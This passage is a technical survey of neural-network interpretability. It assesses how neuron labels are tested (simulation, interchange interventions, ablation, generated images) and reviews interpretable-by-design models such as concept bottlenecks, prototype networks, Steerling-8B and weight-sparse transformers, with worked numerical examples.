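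These results weaken some of the evidence for earlier labelling methods. Raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels in the top layer of AlexNet, but they were essentially asked whether each label fit the unit's top images, which measures recall. They might have accepted broader labels just as readily. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues also criticise crowdsourced tests for typically using only the highest-activating inputs, which they say makes the results unreliable.

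Tests with generated images have the opposite bias. Such a test might compare images generated from the prompt "dog" with images from an unrelated prompt, without checking the second set for dogs or trying other things that might activate the unit. MAIA's test is partly of this kind, though it pools prompts from several labels.

Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement for a score. Network Dissection's IoU passes them, but the water detector with an IoU of 0.053 was still poor. Even when a score is sound, somebody has to look at its value to see that a label is bad.

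### Predicting activations from the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, and then test them:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 reads excerpts of text marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
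3. *Score.* A program calculates the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$.

The correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Suppose that the label is "days of the week" and the text is "She left on Wednesday". If the real activations on the four words are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 2 and 10, the correlation is 0.98. The prediction for "Wednesday" is too high, but correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale.

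This method scales well because no person has to read the text. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, it produced labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Labels improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its answer using the neuron's activations on them, but GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did.

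OpenAI also notes that the labels don't cover how a neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on full stops could be helping later layers predict a capital letter or helping to count sentences. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a version of the test that comes closer to measuring this effect. It replaces the real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Correlation serves as a substitute that takes less compute.

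*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used simulation to test neuron labels in vision models, and those from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect performed poorly. The paper's own method, which describes several roles for each neuron, scored more than three times as high on a measure based on the network's output. This fits the earlier evidence that labels based on the strongest activations leave out much of what a unit does.

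### Labels that score well and still fail

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fit it. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the label. They checked these test sets by hand.

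On average, 64 per cent of the strings that fit a neuron's label activated the neuron (the precision), and 50 per cent of the strings that activated it fit the label (the recall). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

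Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This arguably makes the recall unfairly low, because Bills and colleagues only claimed to explain a neuron's strongest activations. It also raises the precision, since even a faint activation on "Thursday" would have counted as a success. Yet the neurons still failed to respond to more than a third of the strings that fit their labels.

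The high scores came from too few examples. Each score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the probability of this is

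$$1-0.999^5\approx0.005$$

so the label would get a perfect score about 99.5 per cent of the time, although its precision on an even mixture of the two years is only 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and that the problem gets worse as sparse autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

Many labels are also vaguely worded, which better sampling would not fix. More than 30 per cent of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing labels, because its expressions have exact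 meanings.

Huang and colleagues last tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their labels. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001, and given "The year after 2023 is", it should answer 2024. The researchers recorded a neuron's activation on the first prompt and inserted it while the model processed the second. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They call this an *interchange intervention*. Its advantage over switching the neuron off is that researchers can predict a particular new answer instead of just a worse one.

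Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons labelled with numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons picked because their activations matched the concept in the test prompts. The success of this last group suggests that inaccurate labels were part of the reason the others failed. But even with this group, the researchers had to change hundreds of neurons together, and they found no task where changing a single neuron was enough. A neuron could therefore fail the test even if its label is accurate, because the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

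### When the label depends on the dataset

Every score also depends on the inputs. A test using only Quora questions could have given the label "song titles" a good score for neuron 221 in BERT, even though the label failed on text from other sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two causes for this illusion besides the way BERT places similar sentences close together. First, each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which of the four datasets a sentence came from, with high accuracy. Second, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

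They also looked for meanings that hold across datasets. They sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7 per cent of pairs of neurons and words. Within a single dataset it happened for 23 to 30 per cent. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent, though this is still far more than chance would produce in all four. So BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most of the patterns found in one dataset don't hold in the others.

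One remedy is to use more varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, a large dataset built from many smaller ones, and reports that the top examples for the neurons it studied came from at least two of those datasets. This makes a false pattern less likely, but the paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

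### Labels tested on generated images

An image generator can produce combinations that a dataset lacks. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use one to reject labels that don't hold up. Their method works on the second-to-last layer of an image classifier:

1. *Select.* For each neuron, compare the activation that only 1 per cent of images exceed with the median. If the ratio is below ten, leave the neuron out, because it has no clear preference. Otherwise, take its top 20 images.
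2. *Hypothesise.* Crop the images to their most active regions and group similar crops. Use CLIP to choose two concepts for each group from a list.
3. *Verify.* Generate images from each concept and measure the *activation rate*, the share of them on which the neuron's activation is in its top 1 per cent. Discard concepts whose rate is below the average.

A neuron in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26 per cent for images of the beards and 98 per cent for images of the coat, so the program kept only the second label. Both labels came from the images that activated the neuron most, so looking at those images again would not have shown which label was better.

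On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86 per cent for the labels that this method kept and 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect's labels from the same list of words. But Ji and colleagues calculated the 86 per cent after discarding the labels that fell below their initial average. For example, if five labels have rates of 90, 80, 70, 30 and 20 per cent, their average is 58. Dropping the last two raises the average to 80 without improving any label.

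A version without the verification step averaged 73 per cent, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58. Even this version leaves out neurons without a clear preference. The verification step still helps in deciding which labels to trust, but it can't improve the method's other labels. The step also depends on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the average fell to 75 per cent, and the generated pictures looked quite different from the real ones.

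A high activation rate shows that images made from the label activate the neuron. It doesn't show that the neuron is inactive on all other images, so a label that is too narrow can still have a very high rate.

### The macaque study

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The study covered 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area that responds to edges, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Each neuron had a *digital twin*, a network trained on recordings from the animals to predict the neuron's response to any image.

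The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote detailed captions of these photographs, condensed them into a description of the neuron, and used the description to write prompts for an image generator. The twin predicted the neuron's response to the generated images, and a program rotated, resized and shifted each one to find the version with the strongest predicted response. For neurons with enough baseline activity, the researchers did the same with the 15 photographs that activated each neuron least.

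The table shows how many neurons had at least one generated image that passed the threshold. The control applies the same search to random photographs.

| Area and aim | Threshold | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | Above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activate | Above 99% of photographs | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | Below 95% of photographs | 97.6% | 13.3% |
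| V1, activate | Above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | Below 95% of photographs | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions contain information about what activates the neurons. Gemini also found that V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, as researchers already knew from decades of recordings. But the criterion is lenient, because one successful image is enough to pass. A harder control would use images made from another neuron's description, since random photographs may have almost nothing in common with what activates the neuron being tested.

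No monkey has seen the generated images so far, so the study is stronger evidence about labelling the twins, which are themselves neural networks, than about labelling the brain. Lad and colleagues also used only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, which excluded about half of the recorded V4 neurons. They point out that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin probably learned from similar photographs, so some of their agreement may come from shared training. Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because the random photographs go through the same twin, but the descriptions might still fail on images unlike those in ImageNet.

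### Switching off labelled units

The tests with images cannot show whether a network uses a unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in their VGG-16 scene classifier by *ablation*, which here means setting a unit's activations to zero. They ablated the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from the others.

The intact network scored 81.4 per cent on ski resorts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The four units whose removal did the most damage had labels that fit a ski resort, such as snow and mountain tops. Removing all four lowered the score to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 by this measure lowered it to 53.5. Removing those 20 units barely lowered accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When the researchers kept the 20 units and removed the other 492, the network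 still scored 77.7 per cent on ski resorts but could recognise hardly any other scenes.

Ari Morcos and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their 2018 paper *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how selective each unit is for one class:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. If the dog unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its averages are 0.8 on dogs and 0.002 on everything else, so its selectivity is 0.995. Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units from several image classifiers generally reduced accuracy no more than removing unselective ones.

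The two results are compatible, because Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy over all classes. In a network with 365 equally common classes, removing a unit could reduce accuracy on one class from 80 per cent to zero and lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A unit can also have a clear label without being selective for a class. A snow detector could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, but might not be very selective for any one of them. Morcos and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against assuming that a selective unit is important to the network as a whole, but weak evidence against the claim that a labelled unit matters for its own concept.

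To test that claim, it is useful to compare classes related to the label with classes that aren't. Ji and colleagues removed a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly on cats and their relatives. Bau and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off units labelled "tree", trees disappeared from the pictures while most of the rest stayed in place. They could see the concept in the output, so they didn't have to infer the units' role from a class score.

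Ablation can't identify the right label by itself. If removing a unit labelled "dog" makes a network worse at recognising dogs, the unit might detect dogs, but it might instead detect leashes or a certain kind of fur. To tell whether it detects dogs or leashes, a researcher needs images of dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs.

A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. Suppose two units both detect dogs, and the next layer detects a dog if either one fires. Removing one unit changes nothing on images where the other also fires, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both would reveal their role, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs to test.

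The value used to replace a unit's activation also matters. Zero is a normal activation for a filter that is inactive on most images, but other units may rarely or never output it. Setting those units to zero can disrupt later layers, as Geng and colleagues suspected when zeros distorted their scores for circuits. The network may then get worse at recognizing dogs even if the unit had nothing to do with dogs. Using the unit's activation on another real image reduces this problem, much as Huang and colleagues used activations from another text prompt. Removing random units with similar activity also helps, because it shows how much damage to expect from the disruption alone.

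## Networks given interpretable structure before training

Unlike with the units discussed so far, the designer of a design-first network chooses what the units should mean before training. But training can often reduce the error without the units taking on those meanings.

Ji and colleagues survey self-interpretable networks and sort them by the kind of explanation built into them. *Attribution-based* networks calculate how much each input feature contributes to the output, and *function-based* networks link their internal variables through explicit formulas. *Concept-based* networks use named concepts as part of their internal representation, *prototype-based* networks compare the input with stored cases, and *rule-based* networks contain logical rules.

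A typical attribution-based network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,x_i+\phi_0$$

where $\phi_0$ is a constant and $\alpha_i(x)x_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. Suppose that the network has learned to multiply two features, so that inputs of 2 and 3 give 6. It can do this with $\alpha_1=x_2$ and $\alpha_2=0$, which gives the first feature all the credit, or with $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=x_1$, which gives it all to the second. The design guarantees that the contributions add up to the output, but not that they credit the right feature. Designers therefore add constraints. SENN, an early network of this kind, keeps each $\alpha_i$ close to the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$.

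### Turning an algorithm into layers

*Algorithm unrolling* turns each repetition of a known calculation into one layer of a network. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced it in 2010, mainly to speed up the calculation, though Liu and Xu credit them with the first theory of interpretability for neural networks.

Gregor and LeCun worked on sparse coding, which explains a measurement by a few causes out of many, much as a sparse autoencoder explains activations. With a single cause $x$, a measurement $y$ and a known weight $W$, the task is to minimise

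$$\tfrac12(y-Wx)^2+\lambda|x|$$

The first part measures how badly $x$ explains $y$, and the second penalises large values of $x$. A standard method called ISTA improves $x$ in repeated steps. The derivative of the first part is $-W(y-Wx)$, so a downhill step of size $t$ leads to

$$v=x+tW(y-Wx)$$

The penalty has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no derivative, so ISTA deals with it separately. It chooses the new $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12(x-v)^2+t\lambda|x|$. For a positive $x$, the derivative of this is $x-v+t\lambda$, which is zero at $x=v-t\lambda$. For a negative $x$, the answer is $v+t\lambda$. If $v$ is within $t\lambda$ of zero, neither answer has the right sign and the minimum is at zero. ISTA therefore moves $v$ towards zero by $t\lambda$ and stops if it gets there:

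$$x_{\text{new}}=S_{t\lambda}(v),\qquad S_\theta(v)=\text{sign}(v)\max(|v|-\theta,\,0)$$

With $W=2$, $y=4$, $\lambda=1$, $t=0.2$ and a starting point of $x=0$, the downhill step gives $0.2\times2\times4=1.6$, and subtracting 0.2 leaves $x=1.4$. In the second step, $y-Wx$ is 1.2, so $v=1.4+0.4\times1.2=1.88$ and the new $x$ is 1.68. The exact solution, which satisfies $-2(4-2x)+1=0$, is $x=1.75$. Each step reduces the error to a fifth of its previous value.

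Multiplying out the formula shows why a step can serve as a layer:

$$x_{\text{new}}=S_\theta(Ax+By),\qquad A=1-tW^2,\quad B=tW,\quad \theta=t\lambda$$

This is a weighted sum followed by a simple function, as in an ordinary neuron. In the example, $A$ is 0.2, $B$ is 0.4 and $\theta$ is 0.2. With many causes, $A$ and $B$ become matrices. Gregor and LeCun trained these weights on examples so that a few layers could approximate an answer that ISTA takes many more steps to reach.

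Trained weights can keep their original meaning. A single layer with $B=0.5$ and $\theta=0.25$ maps $y=4$ to 1.75. These are the weights of an ISTA step with $t=0.25$, so training that produced them would only have improved the step size.

But this doesn't have to happen. Suppose training produces two layers, the first with $B=1$ and $\theta=0.5$, and the second with $A=0.5$, $B=0$ and $\theta=0$. For $y=4$, the first layer outputs 3.5 and the second halves it to 1.75. This network is correct for every $y$, but the first layer's output is no closer to the solution than the starting value of zero. The second layer isn't an ISTA step for any $W$ and $t$, because a step that doesn't use $y$ can't halve $x$.

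When the weights are trained freely, the design guarantees only the form of the calculation. The training target gives the final output its meaning, but a layer may not improve on the previous layer's estimate, and $W$ and $\lambda$ may not be recoverable from the weights. To keep those meanings, a designer can fix $W$ and train only $t$ and $\lambda$.

### Networks built from physical equations

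The network for simulating waves that Liu and Xu describe keeps more of its meaning, because its weights remain tied to physical quantities. For a vibrating string, divide the string into points $\Delta x$ apart and time into steps of $\Delta t$. The height $u_i$ of point $i$ at the next step is approximately

$$u_i^{n+1}=2u_i^n-u_i^{n-1}+\Big(\frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\Big)^2\big(u_{i+1}^n-2u_i^n+u_{i-1}^n\big)$$

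where $c$ is the speed of the wave. This has the form of a *recurrent network*, which applies the same layer at every time step and carries some numbers forward as a memory. Here, the memory holds the current and previous heights. If training can change only $c$, then whatever value it finds is still a wave speed in the equation.

The value may still be wrong for the real string. If the string loses energy to friction but the equation has no friction term, training may distort $c$ to compensate.

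Liu and Xu also describe *universal differential equations*, which combine known science with a network. In a model of predators and prey, for example, a biologist might write down the birth rates and let a network learn how the two populations affect each other. The biologist can still read the birth-rate terms, but the part the network learned is a small black box.

### Concept bottlenecks

In their 2020 paper *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built networks with a layer that scores named features, called the *concept bottleneck*. One network scores a photograph of a bird on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a final layer predicts one of 200 species from those scores alone.

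Every training photograph needs a species label $y$ and a label $c_j$ for each concept. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the predicted score for concept $j$ and $\psi$ is the final layer, then joint training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{species}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi_j(x),c_j\big)$$

The alternative is to train the two parts independently, with the final layer learning from the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores.

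With joint training, the network identified about 80 per cent of the birds correctly, two to three percentage points fewer than an ordinary network. With independent training, it identified about 76 per cent. Koh and colleagues also used bottleneck networks with ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and these were about as accurate as an ordinary network.

A user can also correct a concept. If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can change that score and the final layer will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true labels, and found that correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

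The design guarantees that the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores, but a unit can still respond to the wrong part of the image. If most of the yellow-beaked birds in the training photographs are gulls, a unit for "yellow beak" could get a low error by detecting the sea behind them.

### Leakage through a concept

Even a unit that predicts its concept correctly can carry other information, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a network sorts photographs into beaches and deserts, and its bottleneck has a unit for "sand" but none for "water". Both kinds of scene contain sand, so the true label is always 1. Joint training could nevertheless make the unit output 0.99 for beaches and 0.91 for deserts, with a final layer that calculates

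$$\text{beach score}=100\times\text{sand}-95$$

The score is 4 for a beach and −4 for a desert, so the network sorts them perfectly. The sand unit's value matches the presence of sand almost exactly, but the small difference that encodes water determines the answer.

Suppose a user looks at a desert and corrects "sand" from 0.91 to 1. The concept is now more accurate, but the beach score becomes 5, and the network wrongly calls the desert a beach.

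Training the final layer on the true labels prevents it from learning this code, because "sand" is then always 1. It also removes the information about water, so the network can no longer separate the two scenes. Some of a jointly trained bottleneck's accuracy may come from such leakage, although independent training also has the disadvantage that the final layer is never trained on imperfect predictions.

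Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. They point out that an explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing the variable even when the variable's name leaves out part of what it encodes.

### Comparison with stored image parts

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*, stores ten *prototypes* for each species of bird. A prototype is a short list of numbers in the same form as the activations at one position of the last convolutional layer. For each prototype, the network finds the position with the smallest squared distance $d^2$ and converts it into a similarity:

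$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The final layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the similarities.

During training, the program periodically replaces each prototype with the closest activations from a training photograph of the same species, so a person can look at the part of the photograph that produced them. The explanation for a new bird might be that its head resembles one stored patch and its wing another. Chen and colleagues' networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on bird photographs than ordinary networks of the same type.

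The design guarantees that the score comes from these similarities and that each prototype comes from a real photograph. But the network measures similarity between lists of activations, and two patches with similar activations may not look alike to people. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that JPEG compression and other changes that people barely notice could alter the similarities considerably.

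Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested prototype networks on people in their 2022 study *HIVE*. Participants' ratings of how similar the patches looked often differed from the networks' scores. The explanations also led people to trust incorrect predictions, and weren't distinctive enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. People therefore still have to interpret a prototype, as with any exemplar.

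### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the developer Guide Labs reported a much larger concept-based network, a language model called Steerling-8B with about eight billion learned numbers. It is a *diffusion* language model, which fills in hidden words within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right.

Nobody could label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used language models to tag a sample of documents and merged the tags into a library of 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to mark which concepts appear in each passage. In a test of only 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fit the words associated with its concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The test evaluated the library, not the language model.

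Just before its final layer, Steerling-8B splits its activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Each named concept has a learned direction, and $\hat k$ is the sum of these directions weighted by how active the concepts are. $\hat u$ is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. The final layer is linear, so the score for each possible next token splits into the same three parts. The model is trained to detect the right named concepts, keep the remainder small, and keep the named and unnamed parts independent.

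Madsen and colleagues' measure of *concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed, rather than from the remainder, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. Suppose the token "goal" gets 1.0 from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Its concept contribution would be 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875, although named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. Steerling-8B's actual figure was 0.876 before instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests).

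The split is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined by subtraction, so it would still be exact if someone shuffled all the concept names. With the remainder included, the final layer receives the whole of $h$, so this is a much looser bottleneck than the one for birds. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because, when they removed it from a smaller model, accuracy on a sentence-completion test levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36.

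### Whether the names hold

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation *faithful* if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that it predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone changes an input or a concept. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for that kind of change. For example, hiding a word is a valid way to test its influence on Steerling-8B, because its training included hidden words throughout. Setting a unit to zero in an ordinary network often lacks this justification.

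This definition is easier to test than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process, but it would count an explanation as faithful even if the concept had the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require an "inherently interpretable" model to use the explained variables in its own computation, to have accurate descriptions for them, and to compute enough of each prediction from them.

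The accuracy of the descriptions is the hardest of these to guarantee. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced some of the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. In the smaller model, they tried phasing out this replacement. A language model then rated how well the tokens each concept favours matched its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept half of the replacements. The model predicted text equally well either way, so a network's concepts can come to match their assigned names less well without any loss of performance.

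Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on the same scale, but its concepts did not always work for controlling what it wrote. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues added concepts' directions to the model's activations to make it write about those concepts. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. They then trained the model specifically for this kind of control, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Text quality scored 1.06 out of 2. Before that extra training, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

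### What the named concepts cost

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent before instruction tuning. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent, and Madsen and colleagues say that these models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. They describe their model as within about 10 per cent of the others on average, which is a fair summary. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks and the mean for five other models was about 45 per cent.

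These comparisons can't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their training data and design. Madsen and colleagues did train smaller models with and without the concept layer, and conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The evidence is suggestive, but the smallest models complicate it because the concept layer takes up so much of them. It made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This larger share makes the smallest concept models look worse and the improvement with size look steeper. Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would be a more direct test.

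### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, fixed the number of connections in advance but did not assign concepts to the units. The OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many units, so concepts should be easier to separate after training.

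To test this, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

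The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1 and the circuit predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds 0.2. For a nested list with two opening brackets among eight tokens, the average is 0.25, so the circuit correctly predicts two. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of mistake from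 studying the circuit, and found it both in the intact model and in similarly capable dense models. This is good evidence that their explanation is at least partly right.

The design guarantees only that most connections are absent. Researchers still had to work out what the nodes meant, which took about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely. They had chosen these circuits for their apparent simplicity. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

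The extra computation required is also far greater than for Steerling-8B. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They have had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

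*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative. But a nonzero weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits one task may not fit another.

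## Meaning added during training or by later conversion

Some researchers change how a network is trained so that the result is easier to explain, without choosing a meaning for any unit in advance. Others take a trained network and rebuild its last layer around named concepts. Both practices fall between post-design labelling and design-first networks, as do tree regularisation and knowledge graphs, the two approaches that fit poorly in Liu and Xu's semantic class.

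### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Frosst and Hinton fitted a tree to a network that was already trained, and the two often disagreed. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, instead train the network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. They add a penalty $\Omega(W)$ to the usual training error:

$$\min_W\;\sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y(x_n,W)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

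Here $W$ is the full list of weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate $\Omega(W)$, a program fits a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions and computes the average number of questions the tree uses to classify an example. If the tree classifies 60 of 100 patients after one question and the other 40 after three, $\Omega(W)$ is 1.8.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the penalty changes when that weight changes slightly. But a tiny change usually leaves every yes-or-no prediction the same, so the tree stays the same and the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change may flip a prediction, and the tree can suddenly gain or lose a branch. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate which changes to the weights would make the tree smaller.

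Wu and colleagues get around this by training a second, small network to estimate $\Omega(W)$ from the weights. Its output varies smoothly, so it has a usable gradient. It learns from pairs of weight settings and true path lengths. The program collects these pairs while the main network trains and adds more using random weight settings. Liu and Xu describe this second network as a copy of the decision tree, with one layer for each level, but Wu and colleagues say it only estimates the tree's size and makes none of its decisions.

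They tested the method on recurrent networks that predict outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and that detect sounds such as "b" and "g" in recorded speech. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. When the trees used 2 to 10 questions per prediction, the AUC on sepsis was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than with standard penalties on the weights. The gain on speech was similar, but the trees used 20 to 30 questions, which is a lot for a person to follow.

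These gains apply to the network, but the reader sees the tree, which agreed with the network on 81 to 93 per cent of test examples, depending on the task. High agreement can mislead when one outcome is rare, as accuracy can for a unit that rarely fires, because a tree that always predicts "survives" would agree with the network on most patients.

A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used information about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the data lacked important variables. But in their tests, the tree and the network agreed least on deaths in hospital, so the network may not follow the same rule. Checking its predictions for those patients would show whether it does.

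The method needs inputs that already have names, such as respiratory rate, and it does not make the hidden units more readable. Wu and colleagues leave inputs such as pixels to future work. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), applies the penalty separately to different regions of the input, so that experts can use their knowledge of the subject.

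### Pushing each filter towards one part

The decision trees for bird and animal classifiers needed filters that each respond to one body part. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced the filter loss that produces these filters. Training with this loss requires labels for the kind of animal but not for its body parts.

The loss compares each feature map with a set of *templates*. An $n\times n$ map has one template for each position where the part might be. The template's values are highest there and fall with distance:

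$$t_{ij}=\tau\max\Big(1-\frac{4d_{ij}}{n},\,-1\Big)$$

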